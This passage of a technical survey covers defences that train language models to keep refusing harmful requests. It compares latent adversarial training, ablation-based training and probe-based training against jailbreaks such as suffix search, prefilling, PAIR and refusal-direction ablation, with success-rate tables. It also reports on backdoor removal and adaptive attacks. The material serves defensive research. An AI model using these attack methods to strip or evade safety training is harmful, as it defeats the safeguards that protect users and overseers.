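Suppose the adversary lowers the probability of the refusal to 0.1 and raises that of the harmful reply to 0.8. With the usual logarithmic loss, the bracket is 2.30 − 0.22 = 2.08. If training then swaps the two probabilities, the bracket becomes −2.08.

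With this formula, the model can keep lowering the bracketed term forever by making the harmful reply less likely, long after further reductions matter. Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by using the penalty $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply. This penalty approaches zero as $p$ does. They perturb four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of each perturbation, and only at the prompt tokens.

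The *embedding-level* version, also called continuous adversarial training, perturbs embeddings instead. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues used it on five small chat models. Their loss makes a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, and one version adds a third term for ordinary conversations. They also tried the $-\log(1-p)$ penalty, but found no setting that left a model both robust and useful, so they capped the losses.

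In their most informative test, a control, they fine-tuned Gemma on the same data without perturbations, and it became no more robust. The perturbations were therefore essential, at least for that model, and training against vectors did carry over to text attacks. Fu and Wang's bound gives a partial theoretical reason for this. But the protection was uneven, and PAIR's reworded requests still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B after the three-term version of the training.

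More recent variants change how the attack searches for perturbations or what data the model trains on. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute needed for the attack by running it on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important MLP neurons. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements about personality, while an adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones.

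### Results on Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B before training, after ordinary refusal training, and after refusal training that perturbed both the embeddings and the intermediate layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. A many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance into the prompt. The figures are percentages, and those for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

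| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Suffix search (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge test (MMLU), higher is better | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the fall in prefilling success from 48.8% to 6.8%. It also accounts for most of the fall in suffix search success, from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training alone and to 0.9% with perturbations added. Perturbations mattered most against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made more successful. They lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points compared with refusal training alone.

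These figures also don't isolate the effect of perturbing intermediate layers, because no version of Llama 3 had only its embeddings perturbed. On Llama 2 7B, perturbing only the embeddings reduced prefilling success from 27.7% to 4.3% and suffix success from 16.8% to 1.9%, so embedding perturbations may account for much of the improvement on Llama 3 as well. When Sheshadri and colleagues used an untargeted adversary on Llama 3 instead of a targeted one, the model kept more of its general ability but was much more vulnerable to prefilling and suffix search.

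The absolute success rates depend on the judge. The table uses StrongREJECT, a grader based on GPT-4o, and the researchers estimated by hand that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. The HarmBench classifier gave even higher success rates, including 72.9% for prefilling on the original Llama 3, but the methods compared similarly.

LAT takes much less compute than training against text suffixes. The standard suffix-based method, R2D2, runs GCG during training. Sheshadri and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through Llama 2 7B and found that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many as plain refusal training, while their own method needed 9 times as many. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 weight update and 3.2 seconds for one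 of theirs, although the R2D2 updates used batches four times as large. The methods that used less compute were not less robust overall. In a test with 40 requests on Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 and 10% after embedding-level training.

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour instead of suppressing it. Their backdoor results are encouraging. They trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless replies, without knowing the triggers. One model's replies to prompts containing its trigger initially averaged −12.9 on an automatic grader's scale, where higher means safer. Ordinary preference training raised the average to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7.

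Their unlearning results are less encouraging. They trained models to forget hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the unlearning had not used LAT and 59.9% when it had, so anyone with the weights could still recover more than half of what the model had lost.

### What the training does to the refusal direction

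Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT made refusal more concentrated. They had expected it to spread refusal over many directions, which might make refusal harder to delete. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with one version trained by untargeted LAT at the fourth layer and another trained on perturbed embeddings.

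For each model, they computed the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction along which these differences are largest, then the next largest at right angles to it, and so on. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-trained one.

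Abbas and colleagues also computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from each model and ablated it in that model and in the others. The last three columns show what share of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. All figures are percentages.

| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals without its own direction | Without the original model's direction | Without the LAT model's direction |
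|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

They conclude that a single vector captures refusal better after LAT. The variance figures support this only weakly. The first component's share grew by about five points while the second's quadrupled, so LAT mainly gathered scattered variance into a second direction. The stable rank, the measure of concentration that Labunets used, is 1 divided by the first component's share. It fell from about 2.0 in the original model to just under 1.9 in the LAT model.

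The ablation results are better evidence for their claim. Ablating the LAT model's direction reduced refusal the most in every model in the table, including the original, which refused about half as often as it did when its own direction was ablated. LAT seems to have produced a refusal direction with less in it that is irrelevant to refusal.

The embedding-trained model appears to be the most robust when the researchers attack each model with its own direction, with 38.1% of refusals intact, but only 13.7% survived when they used the LAT model's direction. Much of its apparent robustness came from a poor estimate of the direction, as in Dang and Ngo's failed ablations. The LAT model appears to be the weakest against its own direction because its activations yield such an effective one, but it refused more often than the other two when the researchers used the same direction on all three.

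Abbas and colleagues describe LAT models as more vulnerable to their own directions than ordinary models are, but the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error. A safer conclusion is that untargeted LAT gave no protection against an attacker who can compute the direction from the model itself. The directions probably transferred so well because all three models were lightly modified versions of the same model, so an attacker couldn't rely on such transfer between unrelated models.

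The extra concentration in the LAT version probably doesn't come from repeated refusal openings, which is how Labunets explains concentrated refusal. The LAT and embedding-trained versions came from the same training code, and only the LAT version became more concentrated. Nobody has tested whether targeted LAT on several layers, as Sheshadri and colleagues used it, also makes refusal more concentrated. A more direct approach is to delete the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it.

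### Requests outside the training data

LAT searches thoroughly around each training prompt but doesn't cover prompts missing from the data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed an early sign of this problem. Their training requests were nearly all blunt commands, and R2D2, a model trained on the same kind of requests, had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely, and it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions.

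Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why trained models still fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Such requests are ordinary text missing from the training set, not the product of a search against one model, and they tend to work on many models. Training against an adversary that searches harder around the existing prompts doesn't help, because a change of tense or language can move the activations well outside the region it searches.

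Hu and colleagues' remedy, *distributional adversarial training*, trains the model on more varied prompts. To generate them, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the opening of a harmful reply and had it fill in requests that could have led to it. An ordinary language model can't easily work backwards like this because it writes from left to right. They generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, and then ran embedding-level adversarial training on these.

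The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent. "Random changes" means many attempts with randomly altered text, and "inpainting" means prompts written by a diffusion model. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
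| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding-level | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Targeted LAT stopped most attacks that search against a particular model, but inpainting still succeeded on 94% of requests. Varied prompts alone blocked most inpainting attacks but few random changes. Only the combination resisted both, so data coverage and adversary strength seem to be separate problems. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack worked for 18% of requests after distributional training and for 93% after embedding-level training.

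However, the comparison favours the new method because Hu and colleagues used the same inpainting technique to write the training prompts and to attack the finished models, though with different harmful requests. Against the four other attacks, distributional training did no better overall than embedding-level training on Llama 3 8B, but it did better against three of them on Qwen2.5 14B. They also didn't test past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the work.

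Their other experiments show that more training data helped only when the prompts resembled ones that work. As they raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the 16 least effective candidates instead of the 16 most effective, it was 61%, at the same level of compliance with harmless requests.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $R_{\text{real}}$ be the average worst-case loss over real prompts and $R_{\text{gen}}$ the average over generated ones. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the two distributions of prompts for a given reply differ by at most $\eta$ on average, then

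$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{gen}}| \le 2M\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. With $M = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the averages differ by at most 1. However, nobody knows $\eta$ for natural language, and a logarithmic loss has no fixed maximum. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't describe the training Hu and colleagues ran.

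The XSTest column shows that adversarial training increased refusals of harmless requests, an effect that Sheshadri and colleagues had missed. They reported 99.8% compliance after training, using harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. On the harder XSTest requests, targeted LAT reduced compliance from 66.0% to 44.4%, and the other adversarial methods reduced it by about as much.

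### Perturbing towards many behaviours at once

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that training against a targeted adversary leaves a different gap, because the adversary always aims for a direct harmful answer. Real jailbreaks also make a model comply by playing a role, writing in another language or hiding the answer in computer code, and a model trained to refuse only direct harmful answers may not recognise these.

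Their adversary has no target reply. It adds one of $K$ unit vectors, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at an early layer and records how far this shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. The average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the adversary chooses the vectors to maximise its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values:

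$$\max_{\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_K} \lVert C\rVert_* \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert = 1.$$

This quantity is larger when the shifts are large and differ from one another. If two vectors both cause the shift (3, 0), the nuclear norm is √18, or about 4.2. If one causes (3, 0) and the other (0, 3), it is 6, although each shift still has length 3. The quantity also tends to be larger for vectors that have a similar effect on every prompt, because the shifts are averaged over prompts and opposing shifts cancel out.

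The formula has no term for harm, so the search won't necessarily find harmful behaviour. In one recorded run with 64 vectors, the share of harmful replies rose from 17% with random vectors to 72% after two optimisation steps. The harmful replies also became more varied in meaning, with some vectors leading to code and others to role play or other languages. Chen and colleagues then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors. They also train it to keep its original predictions on harmless requests while a vector is present, which discourages it from refusing just because its activations are perturbed.

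The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, which measure how harmful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 100, not how often attacks succeeded. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the OR-Bench benchmark that each model refused.

| Model and training | GCG | Automated rewording | Translated requests | Code-disguised requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
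| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Distributional | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Distributional | 3.3 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
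| Mistral 7B, none | 63.3 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Distributional | 7.9 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

Targeted and target-free LAT differ most clearly on requests disguised as code. On Qwen2.5 7B, targeted LAT lowered the score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while target-free LAT lowered it to 6.3. The other two models show the same pattern. Distributional training barely helped on these requests, probably because a diffusion model that writes natural-sounding requests rarely produces encoded ones. Targeted LAT already cut the scores on translated requests by more than half, so translation was less of a problem than Hu and colleagues' argument suggests.

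All these methods made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen, over-refusal rose from 5.6% to 21.5% with targeted LAT and to 12.5% with the target-free version. The smaller increase may be partly due to the training data, which included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on different requests from the same benchmark. On Mistral, distributional training caused slightly less over-refusal.

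Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of behaviours rather than the number of vectors. To test this, they trained Qwen with a set of 512 vectors, with the 64 least similar vectors from that set, and with a single targeted perturbation. The 64 vectors worked as well as all 512, which shows that most of the 512 were redundant. Both sets worked better than the single perturbation. But to separate the effect of variety from that of number, they would also have needed to train with 64 similar vectors.

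They acknowledge that adding vectors only explores straight-line changes to a model's activations, while real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways that depend on the prompt. They also tested against existing attacks, none of which were designed to exploit gaps in target-free LAT.

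## Training models to refuse after the refusal direction is removed

Most of the computation in LAT goes into searching for perturbations. Directional ablation needs no such search once a developer has computed the refusal direction, so some developers remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. They hope the model will learn other ways to refuse that would still work if an ablation or a jailbreak suppressed the direction.

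Training might instead shift refusal to a new single direction. An attacker could then find that direction by applying the usual method to the trained model, so a fair test has to recompute the direction after training.

### Ablation as a substitute for the worst attack

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* introduced the first of these methods, ReFAT. Every four training steps, the researchers recompute a difference-in-means direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, removing these directions from the later layers on about half of the harmful requests. A training step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass on average, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

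The paper justifies this shortcut by arguing that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. To test the claim, the researchers added vectors of length 1 to the activations and scored how strongly the model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. (As printed, the score rises when refusal becomes less likely, and the paper describes adding the direction, which normally encourages refusal. Both are presumably slips in the write-up.)

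A perturbation can easily beat 99 random vectors. If the score changed linearly with the perturbation, the strongest of 99 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have about 4% of the largest possible effect, so a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to the most damaging one would usually outrank them all. A convincing test would have compared ablation with a perturbation of the same length optimised by gradient descent, as in LAT.

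The good ranks also came from the last few layers, where a direction may represent only an output word. After training, ablation was not always the strongest attack. On Mistral 7B, ablation succeeded 21.1% of the time, while AutoDAN, an evolutionary search over jailbreak prompts, succeeded 28.5% of the time.

ReFAT can be useful even if ablation is only a strong attack. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges. "Refusal training" used the same data without ablation.

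| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, none | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
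| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

Refusal training alone did little against suffix search, so most of that improvement came from the ablation. Usefulness fell only slightly, with compliance on borderline harmless requests dropping by at most four percentage points.

The replies suggest that the trained Llama had learned to refuse later in its answer. With its refusal direction ablated, it began one reply with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and then declined to help. Some successful suffixes made it answer in Italian or in slang, perhaps because the researchers had computed the directions from ordinary English instructions.

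ReFAT's ablation figures may be too favourable. Ablation attacks on the original Llama 3 8B succeeded only 53.3% of the time in the ReFAT tests, but 92.5% in tests by Xie and colleagues and 92.0% in tests by Coalson and Hong. The judges and prompts differed, and ReFAT's attack also used each layer's own direction instead of searching for the most effective one. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

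### Ablation at random layers and tokens

In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues compute a single direction from the original model, using Arditi and colleagues' recipe, and keep it fixed. At each training step they pick each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within the chosen layers with probability 0.5, and remove the direction there. This affects a quarter of the positions on average, and which ones keeps changing, so the model has to be able to resume refusing at many points. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model must refuse.

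The table shows attack success before and after training, in percent. The first two attacks ablate the refusal direction. One uses the direction from the model before DeepRefusal, and the other uses a direction recomputed from the trained model.

| Model | Old direction | Recomputed direction | GCG | Code-disguised requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 → 0.4 | 92.5 → 0.2 | 24 → 2 | 87.1 → 0.2 | 86.8 → 0.4 |
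| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 36.9 | 34 → 6 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 30.1 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 → 1.3 | 78.9 → 0.0 | 46 → 0 | 89.6 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.8 → 0.0 | not reported | 82 → 8 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 95.8 → 0.2 |

DeepRefusal stopped most of these attacks, but not all of them. On Llama 2, deleting the original refusal direction never worked after training, while deleting the direction recomputed from the trained model worked on 36.9% of requests. Testing only the original direction would have missed this remaining weakness, which training had moved to a new direction.

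The same thing happened in Llama 3 8B when Xie and colleagues ablated less during training. They varied the probability used for choosing layers and tokens:

| Probability | Success with old direction | Success with recomputed direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
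| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

With ablation at 0.3, the model looks fairly robust to an attacker who reuses the old direction, but an attacker who recomputes it succeeds 73.5% of the time. Heavier ablation stops both attacks but makes the model refuse up to half of the harmless requests, which came from benchmarks of borderline cases.

Even the low figures at 0.5 depend on how the attacker looks for a direction. When Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded 16.0% of the time with a difference-in-means direction and 37.5% with one found by Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search. Xie and colleagues had reported 0% success for two other directions based on that search, but ablating one of these had succeeded only 46.8% of the time on the original model.

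Xie and colleagues also tried two variants that resemble parts of ReFAT. The first used a separate direction for each layer during training, and ablation with a recomputed direction then succeeded 77.4% of the time. The second updated the directions during training, and the same attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. The second variant may have failed for another reason, because it was also vulnerable to prefilling, which training on harmful openings had otherwise stopped. The first result is stronger evidence that removing poorly chosen directions during training may not protect against a well-chosen one.

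### Removing every direction found so far

Engineers say that a system fails closed if a fault leaves it denying access, like a lock that stays shut in a power cut. Coalson and Hong want refusal to work this way, so that losing one route still leaves the model refusing. Their training repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Search by gradient descent for a direction whose removal stops the current model refusing.
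2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Remove all the listed directions from the activations on harmful prompts, at every layer and token, and train the model to refuse anyway.

On harmless prompts, the refusal direction stays in place and the model is trained to keep its original predictions. The refusals used for training come from the original model, because another model's style might distract from learning a new way to refuse.

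The listed directions can overlap, so the researchers can't simply delete them one after another. Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 5) and the listed directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deleting the second leaves (1.12, −0.84, 5), and then deleting the first leaves (0, −0.84, 5), which again has a component of −0.67 along the second. Coalson and Hong instead compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, put them in the columns of a matrix $Q$, and use

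$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{a}.$$

In the example this leaves (0, 0, 5), with nothing along either direction.

They trained five models and ran six attacks on each, including GCG, PAIR and the reversed-word attack. The table shows the average attack success rate and the rate of compliance with 50 harmless XSTest requests, both in percent.

| Model | Success: original | Success: targeted LAT | Success: fail-closed | XSTest: original | XSTest: targeted LAT | XSTest: fail-closed |
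|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 72 | 10 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 98 | 60 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 98 | 76 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 100 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 94 | 86 | 96 |
| Mean | 28.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 92.4 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

Attacks on models given fail-closed training succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the five defences tested, but the difference from LAT could be due to chance (p = 0.051). LAT did better on two of the five models. On Gemma 2 9B, the reversed-word attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against fail-closed training. Fail-closed training had its clearest advantage against PAIR, which succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any model, compared with up to 17.5% after LAT.

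It also causes less over-refusal. Coalson and Hong report 88.5% compliance with harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for LAT. The 88.5% is the average of 79.6% on XSTest requests and about 97.5% on ordinary instructions, so the trained models still refused about one borderline request in five. The training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped.

### Whether the new directions are independent

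Coalson and Hong examined the ten directions from Llama 3 8B. Adding one direction to the activations on harmless prompts cut compliance below 80% for five of the directions, and below 10% for three. Removing all ten raised the success rate on harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a version of the training that removed only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten directions afterward raised the success rate from 0% to 97%.

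The removal test shows that the model can refuse using something outside the ten directions. But the last round of training used the same removal, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked on new prompts. It doesn't show that each of the ten directions can produce refusals on its own. To test this, the researchers would have to remove nine directions, suppress whatever lies outside the ten, and check whether the model still refused.

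The addition test doesn't show that the directions have independent effects either. Many overlapping directions can cause refusal when added, as those for the 11 refusal categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did. Coalson and Hong's search accepts a new unit-length direction if it has a component as small as 0.00001 outside the span of the earlier ones. This makes the directions linearly independent, which is a much weaker property than having independent effects on behaviour.

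Activations on harmful prompts had a clear component along the first five directions but almost none along the last five. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model a non-linear way to refuse, which a search for directions can't capture. All the jailbreaks they measured weakened the first five directions, by 10 to 58%, but none eliminated them. GCG weakened all five by 10 to 15%, while PAIR and AutoDAN mostly affected the first two. This fits with the directions being partly redundant, at least against attacks that don't target all of them.

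### Searching the trained model for a new direction

An attacker wouldn't normally have the directions used in training, so they would have to find one in the finished model. Coalson and Hong tested this by ablating either a difference-in-means direction or one found by gradient search. Each cell gives the two success rates, in percent, in that order.

| Model | Original | Embedding-level training | Targeted LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
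|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fail-closed training did best, with attacks working 2.5% of the time on average. On Llama 3 8B, the difference-in-means direction never worked but the optimised one worked 17.0% of the time, so a developer who tested only the difference-in-means direction would have missed the weakness. Embedding-level training averaged about 5.5%, better than DeepRefusal, and it never removes a direction, so training under ablation is evidently not the only way to make refusal depend less on a single direction.

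Coalson and Hong did not test an attacker who copies the defender's procedure by finding a direction in the finished model, removing it, searching again and removing both. They also did not try removing several new directions at once, as Piras and colleagues did with ordinary chat models. These are the obvious next attacks to try because the defence relies on the model having several routes to refusal.

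They did test two other ways around the training. Prefilling the reply with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on the trained Llama 3 8B, but at most 5.5% of the time on the Gemma and Qwen models. DeepRefusal, which trains models on such openings, had reduced prefilling success on Llama 3 8B to 0.4% in Xie and colleagues' test.

Coalson and Hong also switched off neurons that mattered more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Three of the four original models then replied to at least 85% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The trained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before any of them reached that level. Training had made refusal harder, but not impossible, to separate from the models' useful abilities.

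### Changing how the model declines

Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains the model without example refusals. It uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and classifies replies as harmful or harmless. The researchers applied the method to a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal direction had already been removed, and to Mistral 7B v0.1, which had no refusal training. At each step, the model generates replies, and training pushes their activations towards those the probe classifies as harmless. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to its original ones.

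For a token's activation $\mathbf{h}$, each of $K$ boundaries gives a score $z_k(\mathbf{h})$ that is positive if the token looks harmful. The loss for that token is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\,1+z_k(\mathbf{h})\bigr).$$

A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. With a single linear probe, $K$ is 1 and the permitted region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With several boundaries, the activation must be on the harmless side of all of them, which confines it to a *polytope*, a region with flat faces. The main comparison was between one linear probe and a polytope with 16 boundaries. The polytope was defined on non-linear features of the activations, so its boundaries could be curved in the original activation space.

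The table shows how harmful Llama's replies to 40 test requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed probe does not change during training. An updated probe keeps learning from the model's new activations after each step, and a refitted probe starts over.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Direct request | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
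| Then one linear probe, fixed | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| One linear probe, refitted | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Polytope, fixed | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, refitted | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Fixed probes failed because the model shifted all its activations, both harmful and harmless, across the probe's decision boundary. The probe stopped detecting harm, but the model kept answering. Updating or refitting the probe prevented this, and the linear probe's direction rotated by as much as 90 degrees as the model changed.

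Keeping the probe current mattered much more than its shape, and it is less clear whether the polytope is better than a single probe. The polytope did better when the researchers updated the probes, but worse on direct requests and prefilling when they refitted them. They also tested a single non-linear probe and a polytope with 16 linear boundaries, and all four types behaved similarly. Varying the number of boundaries from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral.

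The paper cautions that its attacks "are not adaptive to the probe intervention", so they can't establish that the models are secure. The GCG test is especially weak on Llama. On the version without refusals, GCG scored 0.34 while plain requests scored 0.76, so the suffixes often spoiled answers that the model would have given anyway.

Removing a refusal direction hardly affected the models trained with updated probes. Their harm scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the original Llama chat model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. But this attack chose the edit that left the fewest refusals, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of these models' replies to harmful requests, so it had almost no refusals to remove. Instead of refusing, one model answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and others wrote repetitive or broken text.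 An attacker who searched for a direction that produced useful harmful answers might do better.

The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless content. A new linear probe fitted to Llama after training ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 87 to 90% of the time, compared with 89% before training. This is useful for monitoring, but it also means that the representation of harmfulness remains separate from the behaviour training changed.

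Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid that behaviour in the Llama trained with the updated polytope, raising its harm score from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning left the original chat model's harm score almost unchanged, at 0.12. The researchers suggest that the safety training was only a small adjustment to a model without refusals, and that further training overrode it, but they did not test this explanation.

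## Retests of defences by attackers who know them

A defence can stop every attack that existed when its inventors tested it and still fail against one designed to defeat it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its defence, try many attacks in private and use whichever works. Security researchers therefore assume the attacker knows how the system works, and judge a defence by the strongest attack anyone can find.

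Researchers learned the need for these retests from image classifiers, whose published defences kept failing against small variations on known attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that some of these defences only obscured the gradients that attacks follow, which made those attacks fail without making the classifier any safer. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences by adapting the attack to each one.

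In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that people who test language models often fail to adapt their attacks to the defence. Many use fixed lists of old jailbreaks or run a general search such as GCG with little compute. For each of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

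The four kinds of attack matter because no automated search for text is yet as reliable as the gradient methods that broke image defences. In 2025, skilled people still found jailbreaks that automated searches missed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail, but not how much computing power it takes to break them.

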